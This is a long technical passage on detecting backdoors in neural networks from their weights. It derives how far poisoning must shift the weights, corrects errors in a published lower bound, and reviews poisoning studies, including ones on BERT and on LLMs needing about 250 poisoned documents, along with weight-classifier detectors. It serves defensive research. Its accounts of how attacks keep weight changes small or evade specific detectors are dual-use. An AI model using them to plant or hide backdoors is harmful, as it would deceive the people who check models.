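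The same formula applies when an attacker mixes poisoned and clean examples from the start, as Gu and colleagues did with their digits. If two linearised models start from the same weights, and one trains on the clean examples while the other trains on the clean and poisoned examples together, the difference between their final weights is again a weighted sum of the gradients. This difference changes the outputs by exactly δ, so it must be the Δ above. A linearised model therefore ends up with the same weights whether it learns the backdoor second or learns everything at once. If the two runs start from different random weights, the difference also includes the clean-to-clean spread.

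Most classifiers train with cross-entropy instead of squared loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident in the training labels, so the weights may keep moving after the backdoor works. For these classifiers, δᵀK⁻¹δ is the squared length of the shortest weight change that reaches a given set of outputs, and training may move the weights further than that.

### A clean input and its triggered copy

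Take one clean image x and its copy A(x) with the trigger applied. Let the output f be the model's score for the target label. Suppose that both gradients have length 1 and that their inner product is ρ. The attacker wants to raise the score on A(x) by 1 and leave the score on x alone, so δ = (0, 1). The kernel matrix has 1s on its diagonal and ρ in the other two places. The bottom right entry of its inverse is 1/(1 − ρ²), and therefore

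‖Δ‖ = 1/√(1 − ρ²).

The length is 1.15 at ρ = 0.5 and 7.09 at ρ = 0.99. If the attacker did not need to preserve the score on x, a length of 1 would be enough in both cases.

The weight change has to be longer because its direction is restricted. To leave the clean score unchanged, the weights must move at right angles to φ(x), so only the component of φ(A(x)) perpendicular to φ(x) helps raise the triggered score. At ρ = 0.99, the two gradients are about 8 degrees apart. In suitable coordinates, φ(x) is (1, 0) and φ(A(x)) is (0.99, 0.141). The change (0, 7.09) leaves the clean score unchanged and raises the triggered score by 0.141 × 7.09 = 1. If a trigger barely alters the gradient, the perpendicular component is small and the attacker must move the weights farther.

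The attacker also needs more training steps. The kernel matrix has eigenvalues 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. With a learning rate of η, each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector by 1 minus η times its eigenvalue. The smaller eigenvalue, 1 − ρ, determines how fast training changes the difference between the two scores. At η = 0.5, the error in that difference halves in two or three steps when ρ = 0.5, and in about 138 steps when ρ = 0.99.

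When the gradients are longer than 1, the required weight change is proportionally shorter. In the two-unit network, keeping f(2, 1) at 5 while raising f(1, 2) from 1 to 2 requires a change of length 1/(√55 × √(1 − 0.8²)), or about 0.22. Applying that change to the real network gives 5.00 on the first input and 1.99 on the second, close to the 5 and 2 that the linearised model predicts.

A real backdoor must leave the network's outputs on many clean images unchanged and work on many triggered ones. Every extra clean image adds a direction in which the weights may not move, so the usable part of φ(A(x)) can only shrink. With many triggered images, how far the weights must move depends on how much the images' usable parts have in common. If these are identical for 100 images, the movement needed for one image works for all of them. If they have the same length but are all at right angles to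 one another, the movement must be √100 = 10 times as long as for one image. A trigger that affects the network in the same way in every image therefore requires the smallest movement.

The required length of the weight change Δ also depends on how many layers the attacker can change. The kernel of the whole network is the sum of the kernels of its trainable layers, so training another layer can shorten Δ but never lengthen it. If ten layers contribute equally, the total length falls to 1/√10, about a third, of what one layer alone would need, and each layer moves a tenth as far as it would alone.

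*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) found a similar pattern in BERT language models trained to classify film reviews, with a poisoning rate of 10%. For all four kinds of trigger, the embeddings (the weights that represent individual words or word fragments) moved farther on average for trigger tokens than for clean ones. For triggers made of added words, the difference was almost 0.1 when only the embeddings could change, but 0.01 when every layer could. This matches the tenfold drop in the example, though real layers do not contribute equally and the agreement may be luck. If the attacker has trained every layer, a defender who looks at just one will find the difference harder to see.

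### Task drift

The theory of continual learning provides a measure of how much a second task disturbs the first. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, define drift as the list of changes in a model's outputs on the first task's test inputs after it has trained on later tasks. The sum of the squared changes measures how much the model has forgotten. In the linearised model it equals

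‖φ(X)(ω_T − ω_S)‖²,

where ω_S and ω_T are the weights after the first and the last task, and φ(X) stacks the gradients on the test inputs X.

Doan and colleagues then ask when forgetting is severe. The gradients on each task's inputs span a subspace of the space of weight changes. Doan and colleagues compare two tasks' subspaces using an NTK overlap matrix, whose singular values are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces. For a single later task, they bound the forgetting by the product of the squares of three quantities: the largest singular value of φ(X), the largest cosine, and a term for how much of the later task the model still had to learn. The bound is low if the tasks' gradients are nearly at right angles or if the model could already do the later task.

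With only one clean image and one triggered copy, the overlap matrix is the single number ρ. Suppose the attacker trains on the triggered copy without revisiting the clean image. The weights move by φ(A(x)), which has length 1, and the clean score drifts by ρ. The forgetting is the square of this drift, ρ², which is 0.25 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.98 at ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0.99, the clean score rises almost as much as the triggered one, so a test on clean images could well expose the change. The attacker can remove this drift by keeping the clean image in the training set, but at ρ = 0.99 the weights then have to move by 7.09 instead of 1.

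Tang and colleagues apply the same formula to the move from ω_P to ω_b. They call the sum of ‖f_b(x) − f_P(x)‖² over a set of inputs the task drift, and use it to derive a lower bound on the weight distance. A good backdoor causes a lot of drift on triggered images but almost none on clean ones. A defender who doesn't know the trigger therefore cannot measure the drift on triggered images, even if they have both models.

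A small drift does not imply a small weight change either. In the linearised model, a weight change orthogonal to all the gradients on X leaves the outputs on X unchanged, however large it is.

### When the linearised model is accurate

Lee and colleagues found excellent agreement between real networks of practical size and their linearised versions, across several architectures, loss functions and training methods. But according to a later paper, *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025), the linearised model often fails at finite width because it does not capture how the weights evolve during training.

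The linearised model leaves out feature learning, in which the gradients themselves change as the network develops units that respond to useful patterns. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, cites proofs that fully nonlinear networks can learn certain structured tasks from fewer examples than any kernel method, because they learn the relevant features. The digit network of Gu and colleagues looks like an example of feature learning, since some of its filters seemed to recognise only the trigger. Such a filter makes the gradients on x and A(x) less alike, so ρ falls during training. A length of 7.09 calculated from the initial gradients would then overstate the weight change the attacker needs.

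The choice of weights around which to linearise the network also matters. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, found that a kernel computed at trained weights tracked a real network's training on poisoned data better than one computed at random initial weights, though some gap remained. The real network learned the clean and poisoned data together, so linearising around a finished clean model can be informative even when an attacker plants the backdoor during ordinary training.

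The linearised model is most promising for fine-tuning, because the weights often move little. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) investigated why a model with a hundred million or more weights can learn from a couple of dozen examples without overfitting. They extended the kernel theory to Adam, the usual training method for language models, and tested it on 14 language tasks. Training often, but not always, followed the kernel when they presented the task as filling in a missing word. For a film review, this might mean adding "It was ___" and comparing the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". A pre-trained model can already do something close to this, so it probably needs only a small adjustment.

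More recent measurements come from Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights, by training a small adaptor. To keep the weights near their starting point ω₀, they added the penalty (λ/2)‖ω − ω₀‖² to the loss. For squared loss and gradient descent, they prove that after training time t

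‖ω_t − ω₀‖ ≤ 2L ‖f₀(X) − Y‖ (1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

Here L limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights, and ‖f₀(X) − Y‖ is the base model's error on the new task. The bound grows in proportion to t without the penalty, but levels off at 2L‖f₀(X) − Y‖/λ when λ is positive.

Their experiments used cross-entropy and a variant of Adam, to which the proof does not apply. The table shows how far the adaptor's weights moved and the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearised version. The tasks are CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2, which involves judging whether a film review is favourable.

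| Task | Penalty λ | Weight distance | Output gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 0.5 | 0.695 | 1.32 | 80.2% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.519 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 0.5 | 0.700 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.336 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.292 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that staying close to the base model makes fine-tuning more nearly linear, but their results support this only weakly. On CoLA, a penalty of 10 cut the distance by 64% but the gap by only 24%. If the gap came entirely from the kind of second-order error in the two-unit example, it would have fallen to about 0.2, because that error shrinks with the square of the distance. On SST-2, a penalty of 0.5 cut the distance by 72%, yet the gap grew. The kernel may still predict roughly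 how fine-tuning will go, but these results don't justify using it to calculate a suspect model's weight distance to within a few per cent.

The distances matter to a defender even if the linearised model is only approximate. On SST-2, changing the penalty reduced the distance from 2.52 to 0.34 while accuracy hardly changed. Two honest trainers could therefore move the same base model by very different amounts for the same task because they chose different penalties.

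A penalty also affects some backdoors more than others. In the linearised model, with the sum of squared errors as the loss, it replaces K⁻¹ in the formula for Δ with (K + (λ/2)I)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. For the same clean image and triggered copy, with λ = 0.02 and ρ = 0.5, the triggered score still rises by 0.99 and the clean score by 0.01, for a movement of 1.14. At ρ = 0.99, the penalty reduces the movement from 7.09 to 3.57, but the triggered score rises by only 0.75 and the clean score rises by 0.25, so the backdoor is weaker and easier to notice on clean inputs. Stopping the training early has a similar effect.

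### When a model learns the backdoor

In most experiments, a model learns a backdoor early in training, which suggests that planting one doesn't take a long, slow movement of the weights. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images in nine different ways and trained an image classifier on each version. In all nine cases, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. The classifiers tended to learn attacks with higher success rates faster, and they also learned attacks faster when more images were poisoned.

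Li and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the backdoor task. A classifier needs many epochs to learn the harder photographs in a clean data set, but in the backdoor task a single pattern always leads to the target label. They argue that attackers cannot easily avoid this, since a trigger that is hard to learn would need more poisoned images or would work less often.

A trainer still can't clean a data set just by throwing out the images with the lowest loss. The curves are averages, and some poisoned images keep a high loss. Some of the attacks work with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images, so the few that are missed can be enough to plant the backdoor. After about 20 epochs, many clean images have a low loss too. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, confirm that the losses of clean and poisoned images overlap after training and that no fixed threshold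 separates them. They instead train a deliberately backdoored reference model that repeatedly learns the most suspicious-looking images and unlearns the rest, which widens the gap between the two groups. This method requires the poisoned data, so a trainer who has that data can use it, but a buyer who has only the finished weights can't.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, includes training curves for three attacks on CIFAR-10 at various poisoning rates, which show some exceptions to this pattern. In most cases the poisoned loss again fell faster than the clean loss, especially with more poisoned images or a stronger trigger. But with the small patch trigger from *BadNets*, it sometimes fell more slowly, even though the finished model had a high attack success rate. The suggested reason is that data augmentation, the random cropping and shifting of images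 during training, can damage a small patch. Li and colleagues had trained without augmentation because it weakens backdoors, so the two results need not conflict.

*BackdoorBench* also compares the loss gradients on poisoned and clean images. For one attack, which blends a faint pattern into the whole image, the gradients on poisoned images were larger than those on clean images and more similar to one another in direction, especially early in training. These are roughly the conditions for fast learning in the linearised model, because steps in the same direction add up. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the gradients on poisoned images were still large and similar, but there were too few of these images to dominate the updates.

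Fast learning does not show that the weights have moved only a short way. For a fixed set of examples, speed and distance are linked, because small eigenvalues of the kernel K make learning slow and the movement long. But suppose the attacker includes a triggered image 100 times instead of once. In the linearised model, each step then pushes 100 times as hard towards the target label, while the smallest weight change that produces the required outputs stays the same. The loss curves of Li and colleagues come from data sets with thousands of poisoned images, so part of the speed they observed may be due to the number of images.

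For language models, the number of poisoned examples appears to matter more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) covers models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments). About 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on all of them, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Smaller fine-tuning experiments showed the same pattern. In the linearised model, extra clean data increases the weight change a backdoor requires only if it rules out directions in weight space that the backdoor needs, and ordinary text that never contains the trigger may rule out very few of them.

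## A lower bound on weight distance from the similarity of tasks

The formula ‖Δ‖² = δᵀK⁻¹δ gives the shortest weight change for one particular set of clean and triggered inputs. Tang and colleagues sought a more general result by measuring how much the backdoor task as a whole differs from the normal task, and deriving from this a minimum distance between the backdoored and clean weights. If this minimum were large enough, a defender could be sure that an ambitious backdoor would be detectable from the weights, whatever its trigger.

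### Tasks as distributions

In this theory, a task is a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and a label y. The normal task's distribution gives the probability of each pair in honest use, and Pr stands for probabilities under this distribution. A backdoor may work only on some inputs, such as images of a 7. Tang and colleagues call the set of such inputs the backdoor region B and write A(B) for the same inputs with the trigger applied.

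They build the backdoor task's distribution by changing the normal one only on A(B). Each triggered input gets the probability of its original multiplied by a number β, and the attacker's labels replace the honest ones. Every other pair keeps its probability. The total is now

Z = 1 − Pr(A(B)) + β Pr(B),

and dividing by Z brings it back to 1. The backdoor distance d is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

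Tang and colleagues call this distance d_H-W1, after two other measures that they relate it to. They incorrectly claim that d is never smaller than the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. If two distributions each put all their probability on a single point, at opposite corners of a unit square, the Wasserstein distance between them is √2, but d is a total variation distance and cannot exceed 1. The bound on weights does not rely on this claim. The same research group calls d simply the total variation distance in a chapter of the TrojAI report by Reese and colleagues.

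Four quantities describe a backdoor.

| Symbol | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| β | Chosen by the attacker | How often the backdoor task presents triggered inputs, relative to their originals |
| κ | Pr(B) / Pr(A(B)) | How much rarer triggered inputs are than their originals in normal data |
| S | Total variation distance between the two tasks on triggered inputs alone | How much the backdoor changes the outputs on triggered inputs |
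| α | d / Pr(B) | The backdoor distance, adjusted for the size of the region where the backdoor works |

An attacker who adds β triggered copies for every original in B produces a poisoning rate of β/(1 + β) within that region. Computing S requires rescaling both distributions so that the triggered pairs alone have a total probability of 1. If a clean model always labels triggered 7s as "7", and the backdoored model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "7" a probability of 0.4, then S = 0.6.

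Suppose one image in ten is a 7, triggered 7s are 100 times rarer than ordinary ones, and the backdoor always works, so Pr(B) = 0.1, κ = 100 and S = 1. In normal data, triggered 7s have a probability of 0.001. With β = 0.1, their probability in the backdoor task is 0.01/1.009, or about 0.0099. The backdoor task labels all of them 1, and normal data never does, so the backdoor distance is 0.0099 and α is 0.099.

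If the attacker lowers β to 0.01, triggered 7s are equally common in the backdoor task and in normal data, and only their labels differ. The distance falls to 0.001 and α to 0.01, although the backdoored model's outputs on triggered images do not change.

### Why the poisoning rate drops out

Let u(x, y) and v(x, y) be the rescaled probabilities of a triggered pair under the backdoor task and the normal task. When Z is at least 1,

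α = Σ max( (β/Z) u(x, y) − (1/κ) v(x, y), 0 ),

with the sum running over all triggered inputs and all labels. In the same notation, S = Σ max(u − v, 0). Tang and colleagues assume that κ ≥ 1 and that β lies between 1/κ and 1, and prove that

β/Z − (1 − S)/κ ≤ α ≤ β/Z.

For a given trigger and a given S, the distance is smallest at β = 1/κ. The two changes to the total then cancel, so Z = 1, and both terms in the sum have the factor 1/κ. Taking it outside gives α = S/κ, or

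κα = S.

Two quantities on the left side depend on how common triggered inputs are, but the right side depends only on what the two models do with those inputs. A bound on weight distance should depend on S, because weight distance is a property of the finished models, while the poisoning rate is a property of the training data. For example, repeating a triggered image raises α but does not increase the smallest weight change that the linearised model requires.

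### The bound and its proof

For a well-trained clean model with weights ω_P and a well-trained backdoored model with weights ω_b, Tang and colleagues state in their Lemma 8 that, at β = 1/κ,

κα √(mL) / ‖φ(X)‖ ≤ ‖ω_b − ω_P‖.

Here X is a set of m inputs and L is the number of labels. The matrix φ(X) stacks the gradients of all the outputs on those inputs, and ‖φ(X)‖ is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a weight change. Since κα = S, the left side is S√(mL)/‖φ(X)‖.

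The proof compares g_P(x)_y, the probability that the clean model gives to label y on input x, with g_b(x)_y, the backdoored model's probability for the same label and input.

1. Express α as an average change in output: α = (β/(mL)) Σ_x Σ_y max(g_P(x)_y − g_b(x)_y, 0). A well-trained model's probabilities approximate those of its task, so they can replace the true ones.
2. Replace each term by its absolute value. This can only increase the sum.
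3. Replace the sum of absolute values for each input by a Euclidean length. A vector v with L entries satisfies Σ|v_y| ≤ √L ‖v‖, which gives α ≤ (β/(m√L)) Σ_x ‖g_P(x) − g_b(x)‖.
4. Square both sides. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so α² ≤ (β²/(mL)) Σ_x ‖g_P(x) − g_b(x)‖².
5. Recognise the sum as the task drift, which equals ‖φ(X)(ω_b − ω_P)‖² in the linearised model.
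6. Use the fact that φ(X) stretches a vector by at most ‖φ(X)‖, so the drift is at most ‖φ(X)‖² ‖ω_b − ω_P‖². Take square roots, rearrange and write κ for 1/β.

Some of these steps need conditions missing from the lemma. Step 1 works only if X consists of triggered inputs, because a good backdoor changes almost nothing on clean inputs. A defender who lacks the trigger therefore cannot evaluate S or ‖φ(X)‖. Step 1 also requires that the trigger make every image rarer by the same factor. Otherwise S would include changes in the relative frequencies of triggered images, and it could be positive for two models with identical weights. Adding up the decreases in probability gives the same result as adding up the increases, as the definition does, because each model's probabilities sum to 1.

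Step 5 applies a result from Doan and colleagues beyond its original setting. They define drift with a single output per input, on the first task's own test data, whereas the proof needs all L outputs on triggered inputs. This is harmless in the linearised model because the formula holds for each output on any input. A more serious problem is that probabilities stay between 0 and 1, but a linear function of the weights doesn't. A linear approximation to the probabilities is therefore poor for a backdoor that takes the target label's probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

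Linearising the raw scores from which the network calculates its probabilities avoids that difficulty. Under softmax, the usual conversion, the change in the probabilities is never longer than the change in the scores, so the rest of the proof still holds when φ(X) contains the gradients of the scores.

### An error in the constant

Step 1 divides by both m and L. Dividing by m is right because α averages over triggered inputs. Dividing by L is not, because the definition of α sums over the labels. With the extra division removed, step 4 becomes α² ≤ (β²L/m) Σ_x ‖g_P(x) − g_b(x)‖², and the bound becomes

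S √(m/L) / ‖φ(X)‖ ≤ ‖ω_b − ω_P‖.

This is smaller than the published bound by a factor of L, which is ten for a digit classifier.

A small example confirms that the published constant is too large. With one triggered image and ten labels, a backdoor that moves all the probability from "7" to "1" gives S = 1. It changes one output by +1, another by −1 and the other eight by 0, so the output change has length √2 ≈ 1.41. If φ(X) preserves the length of every weight change that affects the outputs, then ‖φ(X)‖ = 1, and a weight change of length 1.41 is enough to produce this output change. The published bound would require at least √10 ≈ 3.16. The corrected bound requires at least 0.32, which is valid but far below 1.41.

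For ordinary backdoors it is possible to do better. If the target label is the only one whose probability rises on triggered inputs, the length of the output change is at least as large as that rise. Step 3 is then unnecessary, the number of labels disappears, and the bound is

S √m / ‖φ(X)‖ ≤ ‖ω_b − ω_P‖.

In the example this gives 1, against a true value of 1.41.

None of these corrected bounds requires the condition β = 1/κ, which is used only to convert S into κα. This is an advantage because the condition is hard to reconcile with a well-trained backdoor. Tang and colleagues estimate κ at about 395 for the patch trigger of *BadNets* on CIFAR-10, so at β = 1/κ a class of 5,000 training images would contain about 13 poisoned ones. With 25 poisoned images, the attack success rate was only 39%. For another attack, they estimate κ at about 60 million, so β = 1/κ would amount to a tiny fraction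 of one image.

### How much the bound can tell a defender

The bound is a weaker form of the exact formula from the linearised model. The kernel matrix K is φ(X)φ(X)ᵀ, and its largest eigenvalue is ‖φ(X)‖². If every eigenvalue of K were equal to this one, δᵀK⁻¹δ would reduce to ‖δ‖²/‖φ(X)‖², whose square root is the bound. The bound matches the exact formula if the required output changes lie along the direction that φ(X) stretches most. Otherwise, the attacker has to move the weights farther than the bound.

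If the attacker doesn't have to protect any clean outputs, the bound equals the true length when the triggered images' gradients are identical, and also when they are equal in length and at right angles to each other.

But an attacker normally has to preserve clean outputs, and the bound doesn't account for this. In the earlier example of one clean image and its triggered copy, the bound is 1 at every ρ, while the true length is 1.15 at ρ = 0.5 and 7.09 at ρ = 0.99. Adding the clean image to X lowers the bound. The output changes become (0, 1) and the largest eigenvalue of K is 1 + ρ, so the bound is 1/√(1 + ρ). This falls from 0.82 to 0.71 as ρ goes from 0.5 to 0.99, while the true length rises sixfold. In the two-unit network, where ρ was 0.8, the bound is 1/√55 ≈ 0.13 and the exact length is 0.22.

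Tang and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wants his weights to stay close to the clean ones should choose a backdoor task at a small distance from the normal task. A small task distance is necessary, because by the last version of the bound, an attacker who keeps the weights within a distance r of the clean model cannot raise the target probability on triggered inputs by more than r‖φ(X)‖/√m on average. It is not sufficient, because the weights can move farther than the lower bound. In the two-image example, a backdoor that raises the target score by 0.5 at ρ = 0.5 moves the weights by 0.58, while one that raises it by only 0.1 at ρ = 0.99 moves them by 0.71, even though its task is closer to the normal one.

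For detectors that examine outputs, Tang and colleagues prove an upper bound rather than a lower one. On triggered inputs, the backdoored model's average probability for the target label exceeds the clean model's by at most κα, which is again S, so a small S leaves such a detector with little to find. To show that a small S also defeats weight comparison, they would need an upper bound on the weight distance. No such bound holds in general, because a small drift is compatible with a large weight change.

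The lemma supports a rule that measures a suspect's distance to the nearest of several clean models, but the proof bounds the distance to a single clean model, ω_P, whose outputs share a linear expansion with the suspect's. If the references all started from the same weights as the suspect and none has moved far, the bound holds for each of them, including the nearest, because they should all treat triggered inputs in much the same way. Models trained from separate random weights have no common expansion, so the argument doesn't cover them.

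Even with a shared starting point, the bound guarantees detection only when it exceeds the threshold θ, which depends on the clean-to-clean spread, and the lemma does not include that spread. In the earlier rough calculation for independently trained ResNet20 models, a backdoor had to shift the weights by about 217 before the distance became noticeable. Checking whether the bound comes near such a figure for networks with a shared start would require measuring both ‖φ(X)‖ on triggered images and the spread, and Tang and colleagues measured neither.

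### Distance and detectability in 5,600 models

Their experiments instead test whether backdoors with a larger distance are easier to detect. They used four data sets: CIFAR-10, German traffic signs, ImageNet and VGGFace2, a collection of faces. They trained 200 clean models on each data set and 200 backdoored models for each of six attacks, for a total of 800 clean and 4,800 backdoored models. They picked each model's architecture at random from four. The number of poisoned images was 10% of the number in the source class, so β = 0.1, and every attack had a success rate above 80%.

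Six detectors then had to separate the 200 clean models on each data set from the 200 backdoored models of each attack. For each combination of attack and data set, Tang and colleagues took the accuracy of the most successful detector and defined the backdoor's detectability as

γ = 2 × |accuracy − 0.5|,

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They compared this with α/β, their estimate of the backdoor distance after dividing out the attacker's choice of β. Over the 24 combinations the correlation was 0.9777, and the two numbers differed by 0.045 on average.

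The table gives averages over the four data sets, and the percentages are detection accuracies. It groups the attacks by the kind of inspection they try to evade. ABS and TND are the two detectors that Tang and colleagues classify as weight-based.

| Attack tries to evade | α/β | Best of six detectors | ABS | TND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People looking at the images (*BadNets*) | 0.95 | 99% | 98% | 98% |
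| People checking the labels | 0.99 | 99% | 93% | 96% |
| Detectors that examine activations | 0.65 | 85% | 58% | 64% |
| Detectors that examine weights | 1.00 | 99% | 60% | 72% |
| Trigger reconstruction | 1.00 | 98% | 57% | 51% |
| All detectors, through a low backdoor distance | 0.38 | 62% | 51% | 51% |

The correlation is less impressive than it first seems, because the 24 points form three clumps. For four of the attacks, distance and detectability are both above 0.9 on every data set. One attack makes up the middle clump. The lowest clump is the attack that Tang and colleagues designed, which reduced ABS and TND to about 50% accuracy. Any measure that put these three groups in the right order would correlate strongly with detectability. The relation does not appear within the lowest clump, where the faces have the highest detectability of the four data sets (0.30) even though they have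 the smallest distance (0.35).

In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues varied the intended distance of a single attack in nine steps and trained 200 backdoored models at each. Detectability rose with the estimated distance. The two had a correlation of 0.9795 and differed by 0.08 on average. At the lower settings the distance was always larger than the detectability, which they take as a sign that better detectors are possible. This experiment is better evidence for a general link than the first, but it covers only one attack, one data set, and two detectors that examine outputs and activations.

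Neither experiment tests the bound on weights. Tang and colleagues did not report the distance between any two weight vectors, and the two detectors in their weight-based category do not calculate one. ABS stimulates individual neurons to find those that can change the predicted label on their own, then searches for a trigger that activates them. TND compares a small input change that disturbs the predictions on many images at once with one that pushes a single image towards a chosen label. The two changes tend to be similar in a backdoored model. Both methods need access to the network's internals, but they run the network on inputs and use no clean reference weights.

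Backdoor distance predicted the accuracy of ABS and TND poorly. Two attacks had an α/β of 1.00, the highest in the table, but ABS classified only 60% and 57% of the models correctly, and TND 72% and 51%. Both attacks had high detectability because of MNTD, which looks for inputs on which clean and backdoored models give very different outputs. The correlation therefore describes the best result from a varied set of detectors. A defender who relied on only one of them could miss a backdoor with the largest possible distance.

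Setting β = 0.1 also puts the experiments far from the conditions of the lemma. For the *BadNets* patch, β is about 40 times 1/κ. At that rate, triggered inputs are so much more common in the backdoor task than in normal data that α/β must be close to 1 whatever the models output. With κ = 395 and a source class that makes up a tenth of the data, the inequality for α puts α/β between about 0.965 and 0.990. The estimate of 0.98 falls in this range, but it provides almost no information about S.

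Other estimates do not fit. For the attack in the middle clump, κ on CIFAR-10 is about 55, so β = 0.1 makes triggered inputs about 5.5 times as common as in normal data. This means α/β must be at least 0.81 even if S is zero, but the reported value is 0.67. For the lowest clump, the reported value is 0.37 and the minimum is 0.53. These figures may be closer to S than to α/β. Tang and colleagues say that the column in one of their tables shows S when β is below 1/κ. If that is also the explanation here, the experiments link detectability to the change in outputs on triggered inputs, which is the quantity the bound depends on. However, the link would be with the accuracy of detectors, not with weight distance.

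The estimates of κ are rough as well. To judge how rare a triggered image is, Tang and colleagues calculated the probability that a generative network, trained to produce images like those in the data set, would produce it. They also needed the ratio between the volumes of B and A(B), which they estimated from the average width of each region along 256 directions. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. In a space with that many dimensions, doubling a region's width in every direction multiplies its volume by 2^3072, so a ratio of average widths can be a very poor substitute for a ratio of volumes. κ no longer appears in the corrected bound, so an error in κ does not affect that bound, but it does affect any comparison of α between attacks.

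The same group returned to the theory in its chapter for Reese and colleagues. The chapter replaces S with Δ and defines β as the probability of triggered inputs in the backdoor task divided by the probability of their originals in normal data. This equals the old β divided by Z, so the two definitions agree when Z = 1. More substantially, the chapter extends the theory to imperfect backdoors. A real backdoored model also gives different outputs on some inputs without the trigger, which the chapter calls side-effect inputs, and it may respond to patterns that only resemble the trigger. The new version replaces A(B) with the set of all inputs on which the backdoored and clean models give different outputs, and the bounds on backdoor distance keep their form. A trigger that still works when slightly altered makes the region B larger, which increases the distance. Side-effect inputs could help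 a defender because she might find them in ordinary data.

The chapter has no bound on weight distance and no new test of the correlation. Nobody outside the group appears to have repeated the experiment or compared Lemma 8 with measured weights. A fairly simple direct test would be to fine-tune some copies of one clean model to contain backdoors with different values of S, fine-tune other copies without backdoors, and compare how far the weights moved in each set.

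## Classifiers trained on the weights of clean and backdoored models

The bound on weight distance covers only how far a backdoor moves the weights, but the direction of the move is much more useful to a defender. In the earlier Gaussian calculation, measuring distance barely detected a shift of length 10 (an AUC of 0.52), but the shift was obvious to anyone who knew its direction. A defender can't know the direction in advance, but can estimate it from labelled examples of both clean and backdoored models.

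### Learning a direction from examples

The simplest way to estimate the direction in which backdoors shift a model's weights is to subtract the average weight vector of the clean models from that of the backdoored models. If the shift is consistent across models, this difference estimates its direction with some random error. The defender scores a suspect model by taking the inner product of its weights with the estimated direction.

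Suppose she has 25 models of each kind, each with a million weights of variance 1. The random error has a variance of 1/25 + 1/25 = 0.08 in every coordinate, so its squared length is about 80,000, while the squared length of the shift is 100. Backdoored models score about 100 higher than clean ones on average, but the scores have a standard deviation of √80,100, or about 283. That gives an AUC of 0.60, which is better than measuring distance but still poor.

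She can do much better if the backdoor affects only a few weights. Suppose the same shift consists of 25 weights that each move by 2, and she keeps only the 1,000 weights whose averages differ most between the two groups. These include nearly all of the 25, and the rest are there by chance. The AUC rises to about 0.98, though it would be only about 0.7 with five examples of each kind instead of 25, because more than half of the shifted weights would be left out. If the shift is spread evenly over all million weights, each moves by just 0.01, and keeping 1,000 of them gives an AUC of about 0.51.

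A detector of this kind therefore works only if it has enough training examples and the backdoors change the weights in relatively few places and in similar ways from one model to the next.

### From millions of weights to one thousand

Huster, Lin and colleagues built such a detector in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. They first tried a simpler test on image classifiers from the TrojAI programme, but it did no better than guessing. A backdoored model has to react strongly to a small trigger, so its weight matrices might be larger than a clean model's. They measured size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that a threshold on them was right only half the time.

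A random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees that vote, was trained on the separate norms of each model's weight tensors (blocks of weights, such as one layer's matrix). It classified 64% of new models correctly. The norms therefore contained some information about backdoors, even though backdoored models did not simply have larger weights.

Their main method uses the individual weights:

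1. Group the models by architecture, and leave out any tensors whose size varies within a group, such as the last layer when models have different numbers of classes. Each architecture gets its own classifier.
2. If all the models started from one pre-trained model, subtract its weights from theirs.
3. Divide each tensor by the standard deviation of its entries.
4. Train a small classifier on each tensor alone, test it on held-out models, and keep the 25 tensors that give the highest AUC.
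5. Flatten those tensors into one long vector. For the k-th weight, compute the AUC it would have if it were the detector's only score, and rank the weights by σ_k = |AUC_k − 0.5|. Keep the top 1,000.
6. Fit a logistic regression to the 1,000 weights.

Step 4 prevents large tensors from crowding out small ones. A normalisation layer may have 64 weights, while a language model's embedding matrix may have 20 million. Even if the useful information is in the normalisation layer, thousands of embedding weights can rank above it by chance. Step 5 uses the AUC's distance from 0.5 because a weight that is always lower in backdoored models (an AUC of 0) is just as useful as one that is always higher.

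Logistic regression turns the vector T of selected weights into a probability that the model has a backdoor,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·T + b)).

Training sets the coefficients c and the constant b. The vector c is the learned direction, and the boundary p = 0.5 is the flat surface c·T + b = 0. With 1,000 coefficients and perhaps 100 examples, many choices of c and b fit the training models perfectly, so the method also penalises large coefficients. Huster and colleagues set the penalty's strength by repeatedly holding out 10% of the training models.

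### Why subtracting a reference model helps

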